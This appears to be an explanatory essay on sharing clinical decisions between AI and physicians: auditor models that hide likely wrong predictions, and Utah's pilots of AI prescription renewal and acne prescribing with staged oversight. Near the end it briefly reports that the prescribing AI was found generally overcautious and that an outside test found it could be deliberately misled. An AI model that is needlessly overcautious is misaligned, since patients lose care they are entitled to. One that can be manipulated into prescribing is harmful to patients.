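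A hospital can also choose which cases to give physicians by how much their judgment has helped in similar cases before. Alur and colleagues did this with the bleeding patients by leaving decisions to physicians only in the group where their judgment seemed to help most. Physicians then get the kinds of cases where they tend to have information the AI lacks, even if the AI is confident. But this method relies on averages, so it would miss the 20 hernia patients if surgeons rarely have such information about hernia cases.

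### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

The opposite design leaves every decision with a physician but hides some of the AI's predictions from her. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained a second model, called an auditor, to identify predictions that were likely to be wrong or very uncertain. The physician sees a prediction only if the auditor does not flag it. This is meant to protect her from bad advice without relying on her to recognize it.

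The researchers simulated the effect with records from emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. They took clinicians' actual decisions from the records and used rules to determine when a clinician would have changed them. The simulated clinicians always accepted a warning about certain patients, such as those who were elderly or had many chronic conditions, and accepted one in five warnings about the rest. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. The table gives the Nashville results as AUCs (a coin toss scores 0.5):

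| | Triage: death or intensive care | Discharge: return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.868 | 0.814 |
| Clinicians alone | 0.772 | 0.905 |
| Clinicians who see every prediction | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| Clinicians who see only what the best auditor allows | 0.784 | 0.914 |

Suppression helped with discharge, where clinicians were better than the AI and its bad advice had made them less accurate. It made triage slightly worse, because the AI was better there and the auditor hid good predictions along with bad ones. In Boston, even the best auditor left clinicians a little less accurate at discharge than they were without the AI. Clinicians' discharge scores are also surprisingly high for a task as hard as predicting who will return within a month, so the gain in Nashville may not carry over to other hospitals.

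Real clinicians might also respond to missing predictions. Brown and colleagues warn that if people learn that a missing prediction means the AI was probably wrong, they may place too much trust in the predictions they do see.

An auditor that works from the same record as the AI can't detect that adhesions are missing from it. However, one of the auditors in the study also used the clinician's decision as an input, which could help. If a surgeon estimates 150 minutes for a hernia repair and the AI forecasts 62 with high confidence, the gap suggests that she knows something the record lacks. A hospital could send such operations for review, but it would need her estimate first, and getting it would use up some of the time that automation saves.

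### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah has begun to let AI make treatment decisions. A state office created in 2024 and the agency that licenses professionals can together waive state rules for one company's AI for a limited period. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

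The first pilot, by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew a clinician's prescription for a chronic condition for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A newer pilot, by Nolla Health, lets an AI diagnose acne and issue the first prescription. The app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). Only adults with mild to moderate acne qualify, and the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. It must refuse or refer anyone who is pregnant.

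In both pilots, physicians' review becomes lighter in stages:

| | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Physician checks samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | At least the first 250 in each group of drugs | Next stage | About 10% |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | Weekly |

The Doctronic sampling figure comes from *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, and Bruce (2026) describes the weekly samples in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different terms for pilots like Nolla's. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the last stage has monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time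 and never miss a rule that should have stopped it. If a patient is seriously injured, physicians must go back to reviewing every case.

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If physicians check 100 prescriptions and find no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, using the upper 95% confidence limit. With no errors in 250 prescriptions, that limit falls to 1.2%, and with none in 500, to 0.6%. Such rates may be acceptable for an acne cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that could stop someone's heart. The state says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list. When deciding what to leave to the AI, hospitals could likewise consider the harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo, as well as the AI's confidence.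 They can easily correct a reservation for next month, but it is much harder to find an intensive-care bed after giving the last one away.

#### Who is liable

*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's contract with Utah, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its AI. Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, companies in the prescribing pilots must also insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI, and patients keep their usual right to sue.

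This arrangement shows that someone can be accountable for a treatment without a physician deciding each case. But every prescription also goes out under the licence of a physician the company employs, and in the later stages she may never have seen it. If she designed the protocol and can stop the AI, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for how it works in general. Blaming her for one bad renewal among thousands would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone.

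#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned about only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. It added that the AI checks for side effects and interactions and passes complicated cases to a physician, and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals.

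The board's objection is strong if physicians reassess patients at each refill. If they approve most refills at a glance, an AI that asks every patient about side effects may be more careful than they are. But a patient's physician may know that the patient often forgets to take the tablets, or may already be planning to change the drug, and an AI that asks only standard questions could miss both.

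#### Early results

Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). After about three months of use, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the reviewing clinicians disagreed, the company's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside test found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the AI. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, though patients and pharmacists had mentioned some, such as service at any hour.

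In slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI was generally overcautious. These results all come from the stage in which a practitioner approved every renewal. They are encouraging evidence about the AI's recommendations, but they don't show what happens when nobody checks a renewal before the patient receives it.

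Agreement between the AI and the company's physicians is also a weak test for missing facts. The physicians probably rely on mostly the same records and answers as the AI, so if a patient forgets to mention a new drug, they may approve the AI's mistake. To find such errors, the state would have to ask patients' own physicians what they would have done, or track what happened to the patients.
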